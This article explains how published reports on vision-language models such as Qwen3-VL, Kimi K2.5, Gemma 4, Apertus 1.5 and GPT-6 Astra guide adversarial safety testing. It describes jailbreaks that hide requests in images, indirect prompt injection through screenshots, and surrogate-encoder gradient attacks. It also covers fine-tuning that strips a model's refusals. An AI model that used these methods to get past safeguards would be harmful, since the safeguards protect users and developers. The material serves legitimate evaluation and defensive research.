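# How technical reports on multimodal models inform adversarial evaluation of their safety

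## Vision-language models, their documentation and the vocabulary of attacks

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes text together with images, and often video, and produces text. People use VLMs to read invoices and charts, to help interpret medical scans and to operate computers from screenshots. The companies and laboratories that develop VLMs publish documents that describe, in varying detail, how they built a model, what data they trained it on and how they tried to make it safe. Other people then look for inputs that produce harmful answers or make an assistant act against its own user. This work is called adversarial evaluation, and it often starts with the developer's documents. It is not obvious how much they help, because a documented design choice may point to a real weakness or may have little bearing on the product that customers use.

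### From image to answer

Most current VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) treats this as the common template, and Qwen3-VL, the open-weight family in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), is one example of it. ("Open-weight" means that anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.)

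Software first resizes the image and cuts it into small square patches. The vision encoder, a neural network, turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector reflects the content of its patch and some of the surroundings, because the encoder processes the patches together. The language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and represents each one by a vector called an embedding. The connector, usually a small two-layer network, converts the patch vectors into the same format, so these "visual tokens" can join the text in one sequence. In Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, they enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. The language model then produces its answer one text token at a time.

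The number of visual tokens depends on the image size, the patch size and the connector. An encoder with 16-pixel patches divides an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches and produces one vector for each. A common connector merges each 2 by 2 block of vectors into one, which leaves 1,024 visual tokens, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A one-line question adds perhaps fifteen text tokens, so nearly all of the language model's input comes from the image. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 14-pixel patches and the same merging, which needs images whose sides are multiples of 28 pixels. If the software rounds the example image down to 1,008 pixels a side, this model receives 1,296 visual tokens.

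Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, compress the whole path into one line:

$$y = L(M(f(I)), T)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $f$ the vision encoder, $M$ the connector, $T$ the user's text, $L$ the language model and $y$ the answer. Shapourian and colleagues write out the last step, in which the model gives a probability to each token of the answer in turn, with $v$ for the visual tokens and $x$ for the text tokens:

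$$P(y_0,\dots,y_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=0}^{n} P(y_i \mid v, x, y_0,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

That formula puts the visual tokens and the text tokens side by side, with nothing to mark one as material to examine and the other as instructions to carry out. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces many security holes in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. In a VLM, words in a photograph can therefore act as a command.

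Images also give an attacker finer control than text does, because each pixel can change by a tiny amount, while text can only change by whole tokens. Vassilev and colleagues point out that gradient-based methods therefore apply directly to images. These methods calculate which small change to each pixel would push the output towards a chosen result.

Not every VLM fits the template. Shapourian and colleagues mention Flamingo, an earlier model in which text tokens draw information from the visual tokens through extra attention steps, and "native" models, which drop the vision encoder and handle pixels and text in a single network. An attack on the vision encoder has no obvious target in a native model, so a tester has reason to check the architecture first.

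### Training stages and the two layers of safeguards

Developers seldom build a VLM from nothing. They usually take a vision encoder that already works, take a language model that has already learned from text, and put a new connector between them. The details vary a good deal, but the usual order is this:

1. Encoder pretraining. The vision encoder learns from images paired with captions, commonly in the style of CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021: an image and its own caption should get similar vectors, an image and a stranger's caption dissimilar ones.
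2. Alignment of the connector. Developers freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector, typically on captioned images.
3. Joint training. Developers unfreeze all the parts and train them together on a mixture of text and image-text data. *GroundAnything* (2026), on a model that locates objects in pictures, puts the base training from alignment onwards at more than 700 billion tokens.
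4. Supervised fine-tuning. The model learns from example requests with good answers.
5. Reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, and a reward signal, from human raters or automatic checks, makes the better ones more likely in future.

Shapourian and colleagues stopped after the fourth stage and left reinforcement learning for later, a detail that a tester can learn only from a technical report. Joint training in the third stage changes the encoder's weights, so the encoder in the finished VLM is no longer identical to the public one that the developer started from. A report that names the encoder identifies the starting point, but how much the weights have changed since then is usually unknown.

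Safety tuning, which teaches a model to decline or safely handle harmful requests, belongs mainly to the last two stages. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the main method as fine-tuning on demonstrations and feedback from people. Developers can also act earlier by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Many add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks, train the model to handle them, and repeat the process when somebody finds new ones. Bengio and colleagues call this a cat-and-mouse game because developers need specific examples of failure before they can train against them.

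All of that is model-level protection, because it is in the weights. System-level safeguards are outside the model and include filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of accounts for signs of misuse. A safety figure may therefore describe the model alone or the model combined with these safeguards. OpenAI ran the standard safety evaluations for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) without the system-level safeguards, to measure the model's own behaviour. An outsider who sends the same requests to the finished product may be testing both layers and cannot easily tell which one caused a refusal. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the trained behaviour but no filters, unless they add some.

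### Technical reports, model cards and system cards

In a technical report, a developer describes how it built a model and how well the model performs. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) likens such reports to academic papers, and their main readers are other researchers and engineers. If a developer discloses the encoder, the image resolution or the mixture of training data, it is most likely to do so in the technical report.

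A model card is shorter and more practical. It documents a single model's intended uses, known limitations and some safety results. Researchers first proposed the format in 2018, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025). Google DeepMind writes its cards for developers who might build on the model. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), according to its opening lines, is meant to give them "essential, summarized information".

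A system card covers the deployed model together with its safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product, so describing the model alone omits much of what matters. System cards suit customers, regulators and outside safety researchers, who want to know what the developer tested and what safeguards are in place. They tend to cover safety results at length and engineering only briefly. For example, OpenAI describes the data and training behind GPT-6 Astra in only a few general paragraphs.

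A document's label doesn't reliably indicate what it contains, though. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of documentation from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, found major differences in scope and depth. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of 100 model cards, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. The documents also change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month, once to correct benchmark values that a misconfiguration had distorted. Anyone who builds a test on a figure from such a card should record the card's version.

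### Attacks, access and success rates

Red-teaming is structured testing that uses an attacker's methods to find flaws. A bank might, for example, pay ten people to spend a week trying to get its document assistant to accept forged statements. Bengio and colleagues mention a much larger, crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

A jailbreak is any input by which a user gets a model to produce what its safety tuning should prevent. For example, a user might get an answer by moving the forbidden part of a request from the typed text into an image. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker is whoever controls some material that the model processes. An assistant looking for a hotel might take a screenshot of a web page with a faint instruction to forward the user's email. The two attacks need different tests because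 a model that refuses every harmful request from its user may still follow a harmless-looking instruction on a stranger's web page.

Testers also differ in how much access they have to a model. In white-box testing, they have the model's weights. For example, a researcher can download an open-weight VLM and calculate which pixels to change. In black-box testing, they have access only to inputs and outputs, as when they send images to a commercial chatbot and read the replies. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box testing more strictly, requiring knowledge of the training data as well, and many tests on downloaded models would not meet that standard. They also describe an intermediate category, grey-box testing, in which the attacker knows, for instance, the architecture but not the weights. A tester can get this kind of partial knowledge from public documentation, for example by reading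 what kind of encoder a closed model uses.

An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed on. For example, someone might alter a photograph until a free, public encoder misreads it, then upload it to a commercial assistant, which misdescribes it too. The public encoder is called a surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues count each altered image as transferring only if it changes the target VLM's final answer, not if it merely disturbs the VLM's encoder.

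The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield an unsafe response. If 60 of 400 attempts succeed, the rate is 15%, and the safe rate is the remaining 85%. Developers tend to publish the safe rate, which can make a large change look small. In OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, the safe rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. This increase of less than four percentage points means that the attack success rate fell about eighteen-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

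The judge decides which responses are unsafe. It can be a person, another AI model or a crude keyword search. The choice matters because a judge that only checks for phrases of refusal will count a rambling, useless answer as a successful attack.

Success rates from different studies are often hard to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a team whose new jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time, against 40% for an older one. They argue that these numbers alone cannot show whether the new method is better, because studies differ in the requests they use, the judge, the model's settings and the way they count successes. Counting alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose that an attack works one time in ten and that each try is independent. A tester who allows ten tries per request and counts any success will report 1 − 0.9¹⁰,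 or about 65%, while a tester who allows five tries with the same attack on the same model will report about 41%.

### Three inferences from documents to tests

Testers who start from a developer's documents rely on three inferences, and each has a weak point.

If a report names the model's vision encoder, a tester can develop image attacks on a public copy of the encoder and then try the altered images on the full model. The attack works only if the images still affect the encoder after joint training has changed it, and if that effect persists through the connector and the language model.

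Descriptions of training data can also help evaluators choose test content. If a developer reports training a model on large numbers of screenshots or handwritten pages, the model can probably read text in such images, so an attacker could place instructions there. However, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual study of disclosure by AI companies, lists training data among the subjects on which they are most opaque.

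Testers can also infer likely gaps from a report's description of safety tuning. If a developer describes safety tuning on typed requests and never mentions pictures, a tester may suspect that harmful requests in pictures get through more often. Bengio and colleagues cite findings of a similar gap in text, where chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. But the developer may have done safety work that it chose not to describe, in which case the suspected gap won't be there.

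## What reports on open-weight models disclose

A developer that releases a model's weights usually also publishes a technical report, so a tester can check parts of the description against the model. Alibaba's Qwen team did this with Qwen3-VL in November 2025, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI did it with Kimi K2.5 in February 2026. Both reports describe the engineering in detail but contain almost nothing about safety. The reports on Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 (July 2026) and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) contain more about safety.

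### The engineering of Qwen3-VL

Qwen3-VL comes in six sizes, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. Its vision encoder started as SigLIP-2, a public encoder from Google, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. Most sizes use a version with about 400 million parameters, but the 2-billion and 4-billion models use one with 300 million, so a tester who wants a surrogate for the 4-billion model needs the smaller encoder.

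The Qwen team trained the encoder further, on images of varying sizes, and compared the result with the original. The score on ImageNet-1K, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, rose only from 84.2 to 84.6, while the score on the team's own test of world knowledge rose from 36.9 to 45.5. So the encoder already differed somewhat from its public version before the team connected it to the final language model. These scores don't show whether one altered image would fool both encoders, since that depends on how each reacts to tiny changes, not on how well it recognises things.

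The main connector is of the common two-layer kind, with 2 by 2 merging. Qwen3-VL also has a less common feature called DeepStack. It takes vectors from three levels inside the encoder, passes each set through a connector of its own, and adds the results to the first three layers of the language model:

$$h_k \leftarrow h_k + M_k(f_k(I)), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3$$

Here $h_k$ is the language model's internal vectors in layer $k$ at the positions of the visual tokens, $f_k(I)$ is the chosen encoder level's output for image $I$, and $M_k$ is the connector for that level. Counting the ordinary visual tokens, the image enters the language model at four points.

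An attacker might alter a photograph so that the encoder's final output changes a lot but its earlier levels change little. In a plain VLM, the language model would receive only the corrupted final output. In Qwen3-VL it also receives the earlier levels, which may still be nearly correct. These levels carry usable detail. In the team's comparison on a smaller internal model, DeepStack, which supplies them, raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 74.7 to 76.0 and the score on questions about infographics from 71.9 to 74.2.

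Pretraining had four stages:

| Stage | Parts trained | Tokens | Longest input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Connector only | 67 billion | 8,192 |
| Multimodal pretraining | All | About 1 trillion | 8,192 |
| Long context | All | About 1 trillion | 32,768 |
| Ultra-long context | All | 100 billion | 262,144 |

The Qwen team trained the model on about 2.17 trillion tokens in total and froze the encoder for only the first 3% of them. The team doesn't give the exact share of text in the mixture, and training on text alone doesn't change the encoder, so readers can't tell from the table how much the encoder changed.

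The team describes the kinds of training data in detail. To train the model to read text in images, it used 30 million samples collected in-house and about 30 million synthetic ones that added 29 languages. It also used 3 million PDFs from a public web crawl, spread evenly over ten document types, and 4 million internal documents. The team also trained the model to operate desktop, mobile and web interfaces. It did not publish the data, so a tester can learn what kinds of data the model was trained on but can't check whether a particular image was included.

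### One sentence on harm

Supervised fine-tuning used about 1.2 million samples, a third of them text only and the rest with images or video. The Qwen team filtered these samples in several steps, one of which used fixed rules to remove repetitive, incomplete or badly formatted answers. This step also discarded any question-and-answer pair that was off-topic or could "generate harmful content", but the fine-tuning section does not otherwise deal with harm.

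The report describes removing bad examples but mentions no demonstrations of refusals. The filter may even have removed some refusals, because it discarded whole question-and-answer pairs. If it screened the questions, it would have discarded good refusals along with the dangerous questions they answered. The report's sentence about the filter is too short to determine whether this happened.

Searching the rest of the report for safety vocabulary is instructive, mainly because the words turn up with other meanings:

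- "Harmful" occurs once more, in the account of the web data. The team excluded "harmful or low-value categories", and its examples are advertisements, promotional content and clickbait.
- "Alignment" is the name of the first pretraining stage, where it means fitting the connector. It is also a heading in the results, where the benchmarks measure instruction-following and hallucination.
- "Preference alignment", in the reinforcement learning section, means rewarding helpfulness, factual accuracy and suitable style.
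- "Undesirable behaviors" are mixed languages, repetition and formatting errors.

The appendix of benchmarks covers mathematics, documents, video, coding and computer use, among other things, and includes no safety test.

Between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the Qwen team used text-only distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The small model first trained on the teacher's answers, then wrote its own while training pushed its token probabilities towards the teacher's. The smaller models could have learned any refusals in the teacher's answers this way, although it is an open question whether a refusal learned from text holds when the request arrives as a picture.

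None of this shows that Qwen3-VL lacks safety tuning. The team built it on the Qwen3 language models, which have their own report, but didn't specify whether it started from versions already trained to follow instructions and decline requests. If it did, Qwen3-VL may have inherited refusals and then lost some of them during two trillion tokens of further training. The report gives evaluators a reason to test refusals early and thoroughly, but probably no more than that.

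### Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5 is much larger, with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the usual three parts, with a small network called a projector connecting the encoder, MoonViT-3D, to the Kimi K2 language model. The encoder started from SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP-2, again in a version with about 400 million parameters. It handles video (the "3D" in its name) by processing up to four consecutive frames together and then averaging them, so four frames take up as much space in the language model's input as one.

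The two encoders therefore have closely related ancestors, but the Kimi Team changed the training objective. SigLIP learned to match images with captions, much like CLIP. The team instead trained MoonViT-3D only to help a language model write the right text for each image or video, using about 1 trillion tokens. It then briefly trained just the projector. After that, it trained the encoder and the language model together on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, followed by further stages on longer inputs.

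The Kimi Team describes the ratio of visual tokens in the real model's training only as "moderate". It also compared three mixtures with the same total budget. Training with 10% visual tokens from the start scored 65.7 on reading text in images, against 61.5 for a mixture with 50% visual tokens introduced late. At 10%, the real model's 15 trillion tokens would include 1.5 trillion visual ones, which would give the encoder ample opportunity to change. An attacker who uses public SigLIP as a stand-in for MoonViT-3D is therefore assuming more than the shared name suggests.

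The developers used no images in supervised fine-tuning. In early experiments, adding image examples at this stage had made the model much worse at visual tasks that involve tools, possibly because good examples were scarce. The model instead learned from text to process images by writing code, for instance to count the dark pixels in a region. The developers reintroduced images in reinforcement learning, which they organised by ability (knowledge, reasoning, coding and so on) rather than by type of input. Training on visual tasks also improved results on text, raising the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, from 84.7% to 86.4%.

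The report describes no refusal training, safety benchmarks or red-teaming. The closest it comes to discussing safety is its account of reward models, which are AI models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. These models grade according to "Kimi's internal value criteria", such as helpfulness, relevance, level of detail, the look of generated artifacts and strict instruction-following. It is not public whether the criteria also penalise harmful answers.

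Some of the capability results are also relevant to safety. Kimi K2.5 scored 41.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities in real open-source software, and completed 63.3% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, where a model operates a computer from screenshots. The developers present both results as achievements, but they also help evaluators decide which kinds of misuse to test, since a model is of little use to an attacker for tasks it can't do. The appendix includes the instructions for the computer-use tests, which have a slot for the computer's password. In that set-up, a malicious instruction in a screenshot would enter the same context as the password.

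As with Qwen3-VL, testers have an earlier document to check, because the Kimi Team writes that its fine-tuning follows the pipeline of Kimi K2, which has its own technical report. A tester who reads only the newer report could wrongly conclude that the team has not disclosed details of the pipeline.

### Two reports with more on safety

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers five open-weight models, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. Four of them have a vision encoder, with 150 million parameters in the two smallest models and 550 million in the two largest. Unlike the Qwen and Kimi teams, the developers froze the encoder during pretraining. If the 26-billion and 31-billion models have identical encoders, an image that disturbs the encoder's output in one should disturb it in the same way in the other, though the language models could still respond differently. Anyone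 can check whether the encoders are identical by comparing the downloaded weights.

The remaining model, with 12 billion parameters, is one of the native models, so it has no separate encoder to attack. The software cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, and a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters turns each patch into a vector for the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched series of models with and without an encoder, and found that the first layers of the language model take over the encoder's role. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) analyzes existing open-weight models, and its title gives a similar conclusion. A tester needs the model's weights to attack those first layers directly.

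Chen and colleagues also found that models without an encoder need more computing power to catch up on reading text and screenshots than on science problems. But Google DeepMind's own figures give little evidence that its 12-billion-parameter model, which has no encoder, would be worse at reading malicious text in a picture. On questions about infographics it scored 88.4%, against 89.3% for the 26-billion-parameter model and 92.0% for the largest.

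The description of Gemma 4's data is far shorter than that of Qwen3-VL's. One sentence lists web documents, code, images and audio, with a cutoff of January 2025. The safety material is more explicit. Google DeepMind filtered the pretraining data to reduce the risk of unsafe output and removed unsafe or toxic answers from the fine-tuning data. The developers also mention training on refusals, but its purpose is to reduce hallucinations by teaching the model to admit when it doesn't know. They name five kinds of content that the model should not produce: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as instructions for real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. They report major improvements in all areas of safety testing, which included automated and human evaluations. Outsiders can't tell from this how often the model fails, but they can use the list of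 policies to sort failures. An answer that violates one of the five policies is a failure by the developer's own standard, so the tester doesn't have to argue that it should count.

Apertus 1.5 comes from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe an unusual way of handling images. Software first converts each image into codes from a fixed set of 131,072, much as it splits text into tokens. The language model then looks up a vector for each code, and no vision encoder runs inside the model. A small change to a pixel therefore affects the model only if it changes at least one code. The conversion to codes is also not differentiable, so a tester would have to work around it to use gradient-based attacks, or choose another method.

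Xu and colleagues trained both versions on human or model preferences between answers, then trained the 8-billion-parameter version further using a public charter of principles. Anyone can read this charter, whereas the Kimi Team refers to internal criteria. The report has a section on safety benchmarks and over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Xu and colleagues also ran manual tests before release, on subjects including weapons, offensive cybersecurity, disinformation, health advice, defamation and multimodal prompt injection. A tester can check this list for gaps. For example, suicide and self-harm have no heading of their own, although the benchmarks or the tests on health advice may cover them.

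| | Qwen3-VL | Kimi K2.5 | Gemma 4 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* | Kimi Team | Google DeepMind | Xu and colleagues |
| Encoder | SigLIP-2, trained further | MoonViT-3D, from SigLIP, trained further | 150 or 550 million parameters, frozen in pretraining; none in the 12-billion model | None inside the model; images become discrete codes |
| Connector | Two-layer network, plus three extra connectors into early layers | Small projector network | At most 70 to 1,120 visual tokens per image, depending on the setting; a single projection in the 12-billion model | None; codes enter through the vocabulary |
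| Data | About 2.2 trillion pretraining tokens; many kinds and counts, collection not public | About 15 trillion joint tokens; kinds described, collection not public | One sentence on kinds, with a cutoff date | 4 trillion (8B) or 2 trillion (70B) additional tokens; all datasets public |
| Safety tuning | One sentence on discarding harmful pairs | None described; refers to the Kimi K2 report | Filtering and training measures tied to five content policies | Preference training; charter-based stage for the 8B |
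| Safety evaluation | None | None | Automated and human tests | Benchmarks, over-refusal and manual tests, including multimodal prompt injection |

The row on safety tuning is the easiest to misread, because developers filter data for more than one reason. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveys what developers of popular open-weight models report about technical safeguards. It counts data curation only when the purpose is safety, not quality. By that rule, Gemma 4's removal of toxic answers would count as a safety measure, but the removal of clickbait from Qwen3-VL's web data would not.

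### What the weights add

With the weights, a tester can measure several things they would otherwise have to guess. The files contain every parameter, so the tester can determine the size of the encoder and the number of connectors. The tester can also compare Qwen3-VL's encoder with public SigLIP-2 layer by layer, or run the same thousand photographs through both and measure how closely the vectors agree. The report leaves open how similar the two encoders are, and these comparisons need very little hardware because the encoder is a tiny part of the model.

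Refusals are measurable too. A tester can send a fixed set of harmful requests to the downloaded model, first as typed text and then with the key part in an image, and count the unsafe answers. Without system-level safeguards in the way, every refusal comes from the model itself. The result only covers requests like those in the set, and a clean record leaves some room for failure. If all 300 requests in a random sample produce refusals, the attack success rate $p$ could still be as high as about 1%, because

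$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad \text{gives} \quad p \approx 0.01.$$

In other words, a model that fails on 1% of such requests would pass the whole test about one time in twenty.

How much more testers can learn from the weights depends on which versions the developer releases. The Kimi Team published only the finished model, so a tester sees the combined effect of all training stages. Xu and colleagues published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each major stage. For the 8-billion-parameter version, these are the base model, the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preference training, and the final model. If the model refuses a class of image requests after fine-tuning but answers them after reinforcement learning, the tester knows that the refusals disappeared during that stage. These checkpoints seem to be the most useful release from any of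 the four developers for research on safety tuning, and testers can use them without further explanation in the report.

Hardware costs limit white-box testing of open-weight models. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K2.5 would occupy about 2 terabytes, so white-box attacks on the full model need a cluster of expensive processors. The text part of the smallest Gemma 4 model takes 4.6 gigabytes, and the largest model's takes 64. Many outside testers will do white-box work on small models and hope that the results carry over to large ones.

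Access to a model's weights also allows tampering, such as fine-tuning the model on a few examples until it stops refusing. The developer of a closed model can block this by controlling access, but the developer of an open-weight model can't take back a download. The survey of open-weight developers therefore checks whether they train their models to resist tampering and test how well the models resist it. Refusals measured on the original download show how the model responds to ordinary users, but not how it would respond after a determined attacker spent a day modifying it.

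### What only the report can add

Testers can't determine a model's training data from its weights. Suppose a tester finds that Kimi K2.5 declines a request in text but answers the same request in an image. With the weights, the tester can confirm the failure and reproduce it exactly. The report adds that supervised fine-tuning contained no images, which is an obvious possible cause. Without the report, the tester couldn't tell whether fine-tuning lacked image examples or included many that the model failed to learn from, and these problems call for different remedies.

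Technical reports also disclose which other models were used in training. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team used the older Qwen2.5-VL to rewrite captions, label text in images, filter fine-tuning samples and grade answers in reinforcement learning. If Qwen2.5-VL failed to recognize, for example, a certain kind of disguised request, it may have let the same material into its successor's training. This is speculative, but a tester could easily start by trying the known failures of Qwen2.5-VL on Qwen3-VL. The Kimi Team similarly generated fine-tuning answers with Kimi K2, K2 Thinking and several in-house models. The in-house models are not public, so outside testers cannot examine them for failures that may have carried over.

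Testers have to take most statements of this kind on trust. They can confirm that an encoder stayed frozen if the original is available, but they have no practical way to confirm from the weights that a team discarded harmful pairs, or how many. Apertus 1.5 is the exception among the four because its training datasets are open for download, with fixed versions and licences. Its fine-tuning mixture and preference data are also public, so testers can search them for refusals and count how many involve an image. They can also check whether the training data included a safety benchmark's questions. If it did, a high safe rate on that benchmark may reflect memorization, and testers should write new questions.

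## What reports on closed models disclose

Developers of closed models don't release the weights, so a tester can't compare the encoder with a public one or count the connectors. The tester has little to work from except the developer's documents and the model's answers. A tester would expect those documents to cover safety at length and construction hardly at all, since a company can publish a refusal rate without helping its competitors. OpenAI's system cards are useful for checking this because they go back to the company's first widely available model that accepted images.

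### GPT-4V and GPT-4o

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in September 2023. The company disclosed little about how it built the model except that the training process was the same as GPT-4's. The model first learned to predict the next word from text and images, and then learned from human feedback. OpenAI had already withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from its technical report on that model, citing competition and safety.

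The safety work in the GPT-4V system card was mostly about images. Testers checked whether the model would identify people in photographs, work out where a picture was taken or draw conclusions about someone from their appearance. OpenAI also turned known text jailbreaks into screenshots and measured how the model responded. This was an early test of whether refusals learned from text still work when the same text appears in an image.

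The GPT-4o card of August 2024 gave slightly more detail about how the model was built. OpenAI named some broad kinds of training data and disclosed that a single neural network, trained end to end, handles text, images and sound. This rules out a chain of separate models in which one captions the image and another reads the caption, but not a vision encoder, because a network trained end to end can contain one. Much of the new safety testing concerned the voice feature.

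### How OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra

In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the training data in one sentence. The datasets are "diverse", and a processing pipeline filters them, partly to reduce personal information. The section on data and training does not specify the encoder, connector, image resolution or parameter count. The news site Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which a model runs its internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. Even if that is correct, it describes the language model and does not explain how images are fed into it.

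OpenAI gives more detail on the data in a separate document, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form for the EU market on which the company ticks a size band for each kind of material. Astra's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than 1 billion images and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video. These are the top bands, so the entry for images would be the same for 2 billion as for 200 billion.

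The images include natural scenes, objects, people, diagrams and pictures that contain text. OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and only as a source of text. It describes the websites it crawled by type, including patent repositories, government resources and document-hosting services. A tester can reasonably infer that Astra was trained on many scanned documents but can't tell how many, whereas the Qwen team gave a count for each of its two PDF collections.

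The entry on synthetic data may be the most useful for choosing attacks. OpenAI generated training data with its own models, including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. It also used unnamed internal and third-party models, possibly to generate examples for multimodal understanding and safety. An attack that worked on GPT-5.6 is therefore worth trying on Astra, just as known failures of Qwen2.5-VL are worth trying on Qwen3-VL. The case is weaker than for an updated version of the same model, because OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. A weakness could carry over through the data but probably not through the weights.

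OpenAI also trained on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, including images, where users' settings allowed it. Astra may therefore have learned from the photographs and screenshots that people upload. An evaluation that used only clean stock photographs would miss much of this material.

### The image test in the Astra card

The card's short "Vision" section reports results from a set of tests that OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks in a remote visual browser. That product has its own card, *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025). Each test is a disallowed request that combines text with an image. The score is the safe rate, which counts both refusals and harmless answers as safe.

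OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the previous family. It reported that Astra generally did better and that a decline in the hate category was not statistically significant. OpenAI later ran the same tests on two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, with a significant improvement on erotic content and no significant declines.

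OpenAI's description leaves out several things that a tester would need in order to repeat or interpret the test:

- The number of requests. With 200 requests per category, a fall from 98% to 95% would not be statistically significant, even though the model would be failing two and a half times as often.
- The judge. The card doesn't identify the person or model that labels the responses in this test.
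- The position of the harmful content. A dangerous question typed under an innocent photograph tests something different from an innocent question about a photograph of dangerous instructions.
- The attack effort. OpenAI describes disallowed requests, with no mention of anyone altering the images or rewording requests after a refusal. The test probably measures how the model handles plain misuse, which is easier to resist than a determined attack.

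A model can also get a safe score because it failed to understand an image. For example, if it can't read the handwriting in a picture, it may give an irrelevant, harmless answer. A later model with better vision might then score worse even if its refusal behavior hasn't changed.

Older scores suggest how much room for improvement is left. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, has a page titled *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, with figures from 2025 for what appears to be the same test. The six categories include hate and erotic content, the two that OpenAI mentions in its comments on the GPT-6 models.

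| Safe responses, % | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 main | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.9 | 93.5 | 98.6 | 96.8 |
| Extremism | 96.4 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
| Illicit content | 94.6 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| Attack planning | 95.6 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 98.0 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Erotic content | 99.5 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

Even GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored at least 94.6% in every category. A test on which old models do this well can reveal a serious decline, but it can't distinguish between two good models. OpenAI introduced harder "Production Benchmarks" once its standard safety tests had become relatively saturated, and dropped two prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. But it still used the image test from 2025 for Astra.

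The improvement on erotic content is puzzling given these figures. Starting from 99.4%, even a perfect score would be a statistically significant improvement only with about 1,000 requests, because ruling out chance takes roughly six failures before and none after. So the set may be large, the GPT-5.6 models may have done worse than the models of 2025, or OpenAI may have changed the requests or the judge. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and advises against comparing scores directly with those from earlier cards.

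### Jailbreak tests

OpenAI describes its jailbreak tests in much more detail than its image test. It assembled a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, which are AI models used to get other models to answer requests they would normally refuse. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in generating Astra's training data, to check whether Astra could also resist attackers it hadn't been trained against. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model resisted when tested without production safeguards.

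| Attacks resisted, % | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The attackers had instructions to beat past GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly, and comparing models within the GPT-6 family is fairer than comparing them with GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks in the high-risk biology category succeeded against Luna 26.2% of the time and against Astra 2.7% of the time. Yet OpenAI explains how it made GPT-6 Sol and Luna by saying that they "use the same types of data and training" as Astra, which would have given a tester no reason to expect different results from the three models.

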